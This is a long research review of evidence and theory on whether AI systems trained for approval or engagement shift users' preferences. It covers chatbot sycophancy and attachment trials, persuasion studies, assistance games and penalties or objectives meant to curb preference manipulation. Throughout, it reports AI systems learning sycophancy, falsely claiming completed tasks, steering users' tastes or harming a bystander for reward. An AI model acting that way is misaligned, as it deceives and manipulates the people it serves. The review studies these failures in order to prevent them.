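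People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral chatbot), although they spent no less time with other people. Neither effect is large, but both appeared in a general sample, so they don't depend on a few severe cases.

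Whether flattery changed what these people wanted is less clear. The weekly question was about the particular chatbot each person was using. A woman who has always wanted to feel understood will rate a chatbot higher as a confidant if it makes her feel understood, even if her wishes haven't changed. The difference also appeared early and persisted, which a more appealing chatbot would explain at least as well as a taste that grows with use. The lower satisfaction with other people is better evidence of a change, since friends and family hadn't been part of the experiment, but participants could have been comparing them to a new standard when they answered.

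In a further experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. A company that trained on such choices would therefore be rewarding sycophancy.

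### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can want a thing more while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether friendly chatbots can make wanting and liking change independently.

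Researchers adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, for instance through humour, claims of feelings and experiences, and shows of personal interest. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that corresponded to this behaviour, then added or subtracted different amounts of it to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each used one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or politics, with a chatbot that either could or couldn't draw on their earlier conversations. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single conversation and questioned them again a month later.

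At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the relationship-avoiding ones more than they had at first. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

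As a measure of attachment, participants reported each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster over the month. At the end, people who had used those versions were more interested in seeking companionship from AI in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 after adjusting for their answers at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that interest a month later.

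The last question comes closer to measuring a preference than anything in the studies of flattery, because it concerned AI companionship in general and Kirk and colleagues had also asked it beforehand. People may have discovered a taste they already had, but then their enjoyment would probably have held up better than it did. The 5.8 points are the difference between people with warm chatbots and people with cold ones, so part of the gap may come from cold chatbots putting people off AI companionship. The researchers also didn't check whether the interest lasted after the daily conversations stopped, or whether anyone acted on it.

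The results of a behavioural test were less clear. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Moderately warm versions drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version drew many too, so the goodbye rate didn't differ overall between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

Participants also varied in ways the averages don't show. Liking and wanting rose together for 45% of them. For 23%, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one would produce one additional person with this pattern. A month with the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

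These results suggest that training on ratings of single conversations would favour relationship-seeking chatbots more than people's opinions after a month would justify, because raters would see these chatbots when their advantage is greatest. Training for return visits could also favour them, if people who wanted more AI companionship came back more often. However, engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked with the moderately warm version rather than the warmest.

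Not every month-long trial has found such effects. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomized study by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot people received made no significant difference. People who chose to use their chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but that could be because lonely people use chatbots more.

### Opinions that lasted a month

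Few experiments have checked whether a chatbot's influence outlasts the conversation. One of the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a political position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

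In the first of three experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points towards the position it was arguing for. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, or roughly 3 to 4 points. The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims, not all of them true, so much of the change was probably in people's beliefs about an issue rather than in their values. The Oxford Internet Institute, where some of the researchers work, notes that the effects may be limited outside an experiment if people are unwilling to have long political conversations.

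This shows what a chatbot can do when told to persuade, but not that a chatbot rewarded for approval would learn to do the same. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because arguing against a user's politics risks a thumbs down. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to agree with their users' politics instead.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model in their second and third experiments. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 candidate replies and send the one with the highest score. With openly available models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. But the reward was for persuasion itself, so the system didn't have to learn to change people as a way to reach some other goal. The month-long follow-up was also part of the first experiment, which didn't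 use the reward model.

Knowing more about each person added less than half a point to the effect on average, but in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot's behavior depended on telling susceptible users from the rest. One likely reason is that the simulation had two sharply different kinds of users, whereas most of the British participants seem to have responded similarly to the same arguments. The average could still hide a small group who are easily swayed.

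### Joining reward to lasting change

To show that training on approval changes what people want, an experiment would need real users, a chatbot whose behaviour came from that training, and a measurement of the users' preferences after the immediate effect of the conversation had worn off.

| Experiment | Where the chatbot's behaviour came from | Who used it | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
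| Williams and colleagues | Reward from simulated ratings | Language models | Ratings and behaviour in the simulation |
| Irvine and colleagues | Reward from conversation length, retries and ratings | Real users | Return visits over 30 days |
| Han and colleagues | Reward from hearts, with helpfulness and safety | Real users | Hearts during the test |
| Cheng and colleagues | Instructions to endorse or disapprove | Paid participants | Directly after one conversation |
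| Ibrahim and colleagues | Instructions and editing | Paid participants | End of three weeks of use |
| Kirk and colleagues | Researchers' adjustment of the model | Recruited participants | End of four weeks of use |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first experiment | Instructions to persuade | Paid participants | One month after the conversation |

None of these experiments meets all three conditions. The two company tests come closest, because they used reward and real users, but they recorded only what people did in the app. The rise in return visits at Chai could mean that people had come to want a chatbot companion more, or equally that they had always wanted an entertaining one and now had it.

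Meta could have separated these explanations by extending its test. After several weeks with the three versions, it could have moved everyone to the same chatbot, waited a month, and compared how much each group used it and what they said they wanted from friends, family and AI. If the group whose chatbot was trained most heavily to earn hearts still wanted more AI companionship than the others, the training would have caused a lasting change in their preferences. Meta could also have repeated the test with a reward model trained only on ratings from people who had not yet used the chatbot. This would help show whether the change in preferences had itself increased the reward.

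## Would a machine designed to learn human preferences still try to change them?

Feeds and chatbots mostly earn their reward from what people do in the app. Stuart Russell has proposed machines that would instead work for whatever a person actually wants, and would have to find out what that is. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he bases the proposal on three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

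- The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as far as possible.
- The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A machine designed to learn human preferences would use clicks only as evidence of those preferences. But the first principle doesn't specify which of a person's preferences count when they change, or what the machine should do if it can change them itself.

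### How an assistance game works

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that share a goal only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the version that Russell, one of the co-authors, builds on. It goes like this:

1. Chance sets the starting state of the world and a preference parameter, θ, which describes what the person wants. She sees θ. The machine doesn't, but it knows how likely each value is.
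2. The person and the machine each choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world, the two actions and θ.
4. The machine sees what the person did and revises its estimate of θ. The world moves to a new state, and they return to step 2 with the same θ.

In one example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

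Suppose θ is 0.49 and the machine starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she ignored the machine, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The machine would infer that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each and the machine infers that she values both about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on the items she makes and gains 4.1 on the items the machine makes. The shared reward therefore gives her a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, although nobody made either part of the goal.

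### Why the basic game gives no reason to change anyone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the preference parameters, θ, "static". The machine's actions can change the world and the machine's estimate of θ, but not θ itself. If the person prefers staples, nothing the machine does will make paperclips worth more to her. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, no arrow would run from the machine's decision to her preferences, so the machine can have no incentive to control them.

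An assistance game also removes one reason for the machine to deceive the person it serves. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that the machine's score depends on the true hidden reward, not on the person's feedback. A chatbot trained on approval can gain by falsely claiming to have made a booking, but in an assistance game the false claim earns nothing if the person wanted the booking itself.

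These are advantages over training on approval. But the model assumes that preferences can't change, which rules out any influence on them, so it doesn't show how the machine would treat a person whose preferences can change.

### Turning a tea drinker into a coffee drinker

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household machine makes a woman's drinks for ten days. By her original preferences, a day of tea is worth 6 and a day of coffee is worth 1. The machine could serve her tea every day, or it could use the first day to turn her into a coffee drinker. That first day would be worth 0 to her, but she would then value each later day of coffee at 9.

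If each day is scored by the preferences she has that day, serving tea for ten days earns 10 × 6 = 60. Changing her preferences earns 0 on the first day and 9 on each of the remaining nine, for a total of 81, so the machine does better by changing them. The two plans tie at 18 over three days, and changing her preferences earns more over any longer period.

The machine has kept to all three principles. It works only for her preferences and learns about them from what she does. By the tenth day she is getting exactly what she wants, and her behaviour seems to confirm that the machine was right, because she now asks for coffee.

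If her original preferences set the score throughout, changing her preferences earns 0 + 9 × 1 = 9, against 60 for serving tea. The machine then has no incentive to change them, but it also has no reason to serve her coffee if a friend gets her to like it. This problem is known as preference lock-in.

Judging outcomes by a person's original preferences doesn't always remove the incentive to change them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but his preferences would then change and he would hate it. An assistant that scores every outcome by his original ambition will still push him into poetry and keep him there.

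Carroll and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if the designer treats the woman's taste as part of the state of the world, like the amount of milk in the fridge, and uses one fixed reward function that takes her taste into account. If the function scores each day by her taste that day, the totals are again 81 and 60. If it uses some other rule, somebody still has to choose that rule.

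### Russell's own worries

Russell, a co-author of that paper, had raised the problem earlier in *If We Succeed* (2022). He calls the changeability of preferences "plasticity" and asks whether a machine should help the person who exists in 2022, the one who will exist in 2035, or some average over time. He also worries that a machine could subtly change people's surroundings to gradually mould their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

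Gradual change could be harder to resist than the one-day conversion in the tea example. The woman would notice a wasted day and might complain. If the machine could instead shift her taste a little at a time without spoiling any day's drink, it would lose almost nothing at the start and she would have no obvious moment to object.

Russell compares this with the way culture and propaganda shape people's preferences to comply with existing power structures. The comparison makes it plausible that people can come to want what suits somebody else, but it isn't evidence that a machine would learn to cause this. It also makes the woman's original preferences seem less like a neutral standard, since advertisers, relatives and a national habit of drinking tea may have helped form them.

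Russell points out that newborns lack the rich, culturally informed preferences of adults, so everyone's adult preferences developed through some process of change. This makes it hard to avoid the problem by assuming that people's real preferences never change and that any apparent change is a mistake or a passing mood. He suggests that preferences develop partly through something like inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Children would absorb the preferences that explain what the people around them do, which would help explain why cultures differ even though people everywhere share the same basic biological reward system.

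A rule against all preference change would therefore forbid growing up. Yet Russell finds it hard to explain how anyone could rationally choose to change their preferences, because a changed person is less likely to pursue what they want now. If the tea drinker became a coffee drinker, her total would fall from 60 to 9, judged by her present preferences. She has good reason to refuse the change, even if she would be glad of it afterwards.

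### Serving preferences about preferences

One reply is that the woman may have a view about whether she wants to become a coffee drinker. Philosophers call such views higher-order preferences, and a machine could be required to respect them. It would then be allowed to help her acquire the taste only if she hopes to.

Russell's definition of preferences already covers this. He defines them as preferences among lotteries, or gambles, over complete futures, which include what the woman will come to like and how. She can therefore prefer ten days of tea to ten days in which a machine converts her to coffee, however much she would enjoy the coffee.

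The outcome depends on how the machine takes this ranking into account. Suppose it subtracts 30 points for changing her against her wishes. Over ten days, changing her now scores 81 − 30 = 51, which is less than tea scores, but over 14 days it scores 87 to tea's 84. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, a fixed penalty only delays the point at which changing her scores higher.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes treating preferences about preferences as limits on what a system may do, so that later enjoyment can't outweigh them. But one of its proposed limits depends on whether the person would endorse the whole course of events, judged by her *final* preferences. A contented coffee drinker probably would, so a machine that had made her like coffee would pass this test. The proposal also includes limits on manipulation, which would have to rule out the change in this case.

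People's views about their own preferences can also change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have decided on reflection that the rule was too strict. An assistant that maximizes her future satisfaction could avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer wants the rule, and she would then endorse what it had done.

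The reply works best if the machine has to go by the views on preference change that the person held before it began to influence her. That would protect the tea drinker, but it would also sometimes hold people to views they would have been right to abandon, and it gives no guidance for a newborn, who has no such views yet.

### Averaging over past and future selves

Another reply is to count the preferences of both the tea drinker and the coffee drinker. When Russell mentions a time-averaged person, he cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020). Pettigrew proposes that a person making a decision should give some weight to what her past and future selves value, as well as what she values now.

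How this works out for the tea drinker depends on the weights:

| Whose preferences set the score | Ten days of tea | Changing her to coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each day | 60 | 81 |
| Her original ones | 60 | 9 |
| The tea drinker's and the coffee drinker's, weighted equally | 60 | 45 |
| The same two, weighted by how many days each exists | 60 | 73.8 |

For the two averages, each woman scores all ten days, and the table combines their totals. If the machine serves only tea, the coffee drinker never exists and the score is 60 either way.

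Equal weights protect the tea drinker, but weighting each preference by how long she holds it doesn't. If the machine converts her on the first day, she is a tea drinker for one day and a coffee drinker for nine, so the total is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 81 = 73.8. The machine can therefore affect how the change is judged, because converting her sooner gives more weight to the coffee drinker, who approves of it.

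Fixing the weights in advance closes that loophole. In this example, changing her is then worthwhile only if the tea drinker's weight is below about 0.29. But somebody has to choose the weights, and it is unclear why a coffee drinker whom the machine created should have any say in whether creating her was right. Pettigrew writes about people making their own decisions, where it seems reasonable for each person to settle how much her future self matters to her. A machine deciding for her would have to get the weights from her or from someone else. Carroll and colleagues cite his book, among other works, to support their doubt that there is a single correct way to combine a person's changing preferences.

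### Does it help to keep the machine uncertain?

Russell's second principle gives a machine a reason to let people correct it. Suppose a cup of tea this afternoon has a 70% chance of being worth 6 to the woman and a 30% chance of being worth −10, because it would keep her awake. Serving it without asking is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 on average. If she can stop the machine and does so whenever she doesn't want the tea, the average rises to 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. Letting her intervene raises the machine's average score because she has information about that score that the machine lacks.

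*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that uncertainty about what a person values gives a machine an incentive to seek her supervision.

This reason for deferring to her is much weaker when the machine can change her. Suppose she would forbid the conversion if the machine asked. If each day is scored by her preferences on that day, asking lowers the machine's total from 81 to 60. The machine learns from her objection only what she wants today, which it already knew, while most of the 81 points come from the preferences she would have after the conversion. She may have no better idea than the machine of how much she would enjoy coffee then.

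The machine might be unsure how the conversion would turn out. Suppose she could end up valuing coffee at either 9 or 3 and could not go back to tea. Changing her would then have the higher expected score whenever the chance of 9 was above about 61%. This uncertainty lowers the expected score of influencing her, but a machine that had watched a thousand other tea drinkers might not be very uncertain.

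The machine could also be unsure *which* preferences ought to count. If it gives a probability q to her preferences on each day and 1 − q to her original ones, changing her is worth 81q + 9(1 − q), which exceeds 60 when q is above about 0.71. This is the same calculation as averaging with fixed weights. Russell notes that if no evidence could resolve uncertainty about an objective, that uncertainty is equivalent to having a definite, average objective. The machine can learn from the woman's behaviour that she likes tea now and coffee later, but it is hard to see how it could learn from watching her which of the two preferences it should have served.

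So uncertainty alone doesn't remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues remove the uncertainty by assuming that the machine knows all of a person's possible preferences and exactly how its actions would change them, and they still find no objective that handles every case well. They conclude that the difficulty comes from preference change itself.

A machine's uncertainty also covers only the possibilities in its model. Hadfield-Menell's thesis studies a robot that follows a person's orders but whose model of their preferences leaves out something they care about. The robot keeps making mistakes however long it learns. Similarly, a machine whose model leaves out the woman's wish to keep her own tastes won't discover that wish from more evidence about her favourite drinks.

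Uncertainty might help more if designers also treated people's tastes as something the machine shouldn't change without a reason. Russell reports that a machine in an assistance game will generally interfere as little as possible, to avoid changing features of the world whose value it is uncertain about. If the woman's liking for tea were one of those features, the machine would have some reason to leave it alone. But this protection would last only while the machine was uncertain about the value of the change, and would weaken as it learned how much people who switch to coffee enjoy it.

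### Have newer models given up the fixed goal?

Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP that the basic game is meant to be the simplest case, and that the real situation involves many people and rewards that change over time. Recent work has made assistance games far larger and improved the algorithms, but has mostly kept the assumption that the machine can't affect what people want.

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people build houses in a version of the game Minecraft. Only the player sees the plan of the house. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer. The assistant learns from corrections. For example, if it builds the walls too high and the player breaks one block, it works out the right height and removes the other extra blocks.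 Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

The house plan is drawn at the start of each game and stays the same. That is reasonable for a house with a blueprint, and it means the assistant can't gain by persuading the player to want a different house. A machine working for a real client might be able to gain by changing what the client wants.

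A simulation can also look up the true plan when it computes the score, but nobody can look up a real person's preferences. If designers estimate them from what she currently says and does, the machine's score will tend to follow her current preferences, and the machine could again earn the 81 points. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having a second language model judge, from a written description of the user's task, whether the chatbot completed it. This should work well for code that has to pass a set of tests. It is less clear how it would work for someone deciding whether to leave her job, because what she wants may change during the conversation, partly in response to the chatbot.

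Small changes to how an assistant is rewarded can also matter. In one comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded an assistant only for its own actions, to make learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Another recent paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), also sets the goal at the start.

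*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Russell, lets preferences change from one round to the next. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, then the assistant sees her action and responds. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated games of this kind. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward is at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned.

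However, the whole sequence of preferences is settled before the first round. The woman may want tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, but what the assistant gives her on Monday can't affect what she wants on Tuesday. The guarantee therefore covers people whose preferences change, but only if the assistant doesn't cause the change.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also consider preferences that respond to earlier rounds, but in their version an opponent picks each preference to make the person and the assistant fail. In one such game, the person wants one of three things but has only two signals to tell the assistant which, and the assistant earns a point for guessing correctly. The opponent can hold the pair to an average of half a point per round, although the best fixed strategies would have earned at least two thirds of a point.

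By contrast, an assistant that could influence her preferences so that she wanted the same thing in every round would guess correctly every time and earn a full point, even if the two of them communicated no better.

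## How can unwanted preference shifts be measured and prevented?

Nobody can observe what people would have wanted without a system, so researchers measure preference shifts using stand-ins, each of which relies on an assumption.

### Three baselines

The easiest baseline is what the person wanted at the start. This assumes that her preferences would not have changed without the feed. If a friend gets the woman from the running example interested in marathons, the change is wrongly attributed to the feed. Training the feed to minimize the changes attributed to it would then reward it for keeping her on cooking videos. Carroll and colleagues used this baseline in 2022, but they called it very crude and did not want a system to optimize it alone.

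The researchers also used an estimate of how a user's preferences would have developed under random recommendations. Ideally, they would have compared her with someone who could see and absorb everything on offer, but no such person exists. Random recommendations aren't optimized for any goal, but they aren't neutral either, because a random selection from a catalogue full of running videos will be mostly running videos. In the researchers' own simulation, random recommendations also shifted people's preferences, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

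In 2024, Carroll and colleagues used a third baseline, which is how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. For an exercise app, doing nothing means sending no nudges, but a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, they treat showing honest news as doing nothing because a site that ranks stories by votes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Removing the feed altogether would raise a different problem, since the woman might spend the time on another app that changes her too.

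The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured effect. In the earlier example, the feed's effect on the woman's interest in running was 6 points measured from January, but 2 points measured against a year without the app. If random videos would have brought her interest to 5 instead of 8, the effect measured against random videos would be 3 points.

### Predicting a shift before release

A company can estimate some of these baselines by giving a random group of users a different feed, as Twitter did with its chronological group. But this reveals the effects of a new recommender only after people have used it. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method tries to predict them from records of how people used earlier recommenders:

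1. A model reads what a user saw and what she chose, and estimates her current preferences.
2. An assumed formula turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice. It is the formula described earlier, in which people usually, but not always, pick what they value most.
3. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people actually made. The model never sees anyone's true preferences.
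4. To try out a new recommender, the software lets it pick some items, predicts the user's choice, adds that choice to her history and repeats the process.

An earlier feed may already have changed what existing users want, so a second model uses their later choices to estimate what they wanted at the start. The software can then simulate how their preferences would have developed with a different recommender from the first day.

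Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, using 7,500 for training and 2,500 for checking. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with preferences near 270 degrees were the most consistent in picking items they valued, so a recommender could get more reward by shifting people's preferences in that direction.

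The model estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the rules by which they changed. It also predicted fairly accurately how people's preferences would change under random recommendations, although its training data came from other recommenders.

The researchers then trained recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting preferences. Recommenders without the penalty maximized only engagement, measured as the value of the chosen items by users' preferences at each step. Recommenders with the penalty maximized an equally weighted sum of engagement, the items' value by users' initial preferences, and the items' value by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. The table gives average totals over a simulated history.

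| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but the items people chose had no net value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalized recommender was trained to maximize exactly that score, which makes the gain less impressive. Engagement fell by about 30%, to below what the myopic recommender achieved without a penalty, and this drop is more informative than the gain in score.

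In the last row, the items were worth 6.21 by people's initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. The penalized recommender therefore served people's old tastes better than their present ones, and some of its good score came from failing to keep up as their tastes changed.

A real company couldn't look up users' true preferences, and training an unpenalized recommender on real users would be risky. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training inside their learned model. Judged by the true preferences, the penalized recommender still did far better, with a combined score of 15.52 against 3.36. But the model estimated the unpenalized recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company using the model to choose between the two recommenders would have chosen correctly, but one using it only to decide whether the unpenalized recommender was safe enough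 to release could have been badly misled.

These results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work on real people. Carroll and colleagues point out that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways, for instance through beliefs about the world, and that learning these patterns may take much more data. They also set up the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences, so the simulation can't show how often that happens elsewhere. Finally, they use "preference" to mean whatever explains a person's choice at that moment, so a party guest who keeps eating chips while hoping that someone will take the bowl away would count as preferring chips.

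### When choices fit two explanations

The method also assumes a formula linking preferences to choices, and if that formula is wrong, the estimated preferences may be wrong too. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong formula tended to predict choices less well, which could alert a company to the problem. That check fails when two different explanations predict exactly the same choices.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that this can happen. Their simulated user learns by trial which of several options satisfies her, and she picks each option with a probability equal to her estimate of the chance that it is the best. A biased user recognizes a good outcome as good with probability u and mistakes a bad one for good with probability v. If an option satisfies people with probability μ, she experiences it as satisfying with probability uμ + v(1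 − μ).

Suppose cooking videos satisfy a viewer 60% of the time and running videos 30%. She recognizes every good video but mistakes half the disappointing ones for good ones. She will feel satisfied by 80% of the cooking videos (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) and 65% of the running videos (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7). If an unbiased viewer started with the same beliefs and the videos really satisfied him 80% and 65% of the time, he would make each choice with the same probability as she would. More records of their choices would therefore never help to tell them apart. In simulations, software designed to distinguish them was right half the time, no better than guessing.

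The proof concerns a fixed bias, not a shift in preferences, but it reveals a problem with measuring shifts. If a feed made the viewer less critical, her choices would change in the same way as if the videos suited her better.

An observer who can intervene gets more evidence. Biechy and colleagues studied users with confirmation bias, who tend to disregard disappointments from an option they already believe in. In their method, the observer makes one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to distinguish the two kinds of user reliably. Waiting for users to pick the option themselves took 27 rounds but imposed about 40% fewer failures on unbiased users.

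The test, which relies on forced failures, can't detect a bias that makes the viewer sometimes overlook good outcomes but never mistake a bad one for good. Biechy and colleagues also say that 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive for real users, and that companies should not fabricate outcomes. Asking people directly what they want would be less intrusive.

### Taking away the reward for influence

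Carroll and colleagues' penalty discourages a system from shifting preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive to shift them in the first place. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it by acting on it deliberately. Users' preferences are an example. Few engineers would want to specify which political views a feed should encourage, but they could still design its objective so that changing anyone's views does not raise its score.

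A path-specific objective counts all of an action's effects on reward except those that pass through the delicate part. In the earlier example, a marathon video on Monday raised the chance of a click on Wednesday's running video from 0.4 to 0.6 by changing the viewer's interests. Ordinary long-term training credits Monday's video with the extra 0.2. If the default on Monday is a cooking video, a path-specific objective scores Wednesday as if the viewer's interests had developed under that default, so it uses a chance of 0.4 whatever the feed showed on Monday. The marathon video therefore gets credit only for clicks on Monday.

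Designers have to choose the default, which again raises the question of baselines. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how preferences would develop under a policy the designer trusts, assuming a rule for how they change naturally, or holding them fixed at their present values. They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice. The frozen user model that Everitt and colleagues proposed holds preferences fixed.

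A path-specific objective removes an agent's reward for influencing people without forbidding the influence. In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

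A feed trained this way would also respond if a friend got the woman interested in running. But nothing in the objective discourages accidents. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by mistake and then benefited from it.

They also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. Over 100 runs, users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommender was about as accurate. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but ended with more of it. Accidental influence also mattered here, and some drift remained because even completely random recommendations change these users somewhat.

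By design, the method made no noticeable difference to which users came back. Farquhar and colleagues considered it fair for a feed to win loyalty by serving people well, so they did not treat loyalty as delicate. But a feed could therefore still gain from population change, by keeping the users who are easiest to predict and losing the rest.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many sides. The 2023 experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because seven weeks of the algorithmic feed shifted several political opinions, whether or not the algorithm had learned to shift them. Farquhar and colleagues also say the assumption could fail if the posts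 that most interest a user, given how she sees the world, are the ones that would radicalize her. A feed optimized only for immediate clicks would then show her those posts.

The objective is also hard to calculate for real people. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't determine how much of an action's effect came from changing someone's preferences. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions, so they would probably have to rely on a learned model of users, with the weaknesses described above.

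### Whose preferences should keep the score?

A path-specific objective judges the future by the preferences a person would have had by default. Designers could instead use the preferences of other versions of her. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, partly by working out what an ideal system would do under each in some simple cases. These included three cases discussed earlier: Bob, who could become a conspiracy theorist; the man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life; and Diana, who resents being told to exercise until she has done it.

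| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Would-be poet | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Influences him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Influences him | Pushes him into poetry | Nudges her |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
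| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those that would have developed if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but the system may not affect how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
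| ParetoUD | Every version the person could come to have, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

Real-time and final reward encourage influence most directly. Final reward does so more strongly because it judges everything by Bob's new preferences and ignores his old ones. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Myopic reward ignores gains from later steps, but it still favours clickbait.

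Initial reward has the opposite fault, preference lock-in, which would keep the tea drinker on tea even after a friend got her to like coffee. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to win him back if he loses interest. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because the system would have kept him as he was and he would give the same answers.

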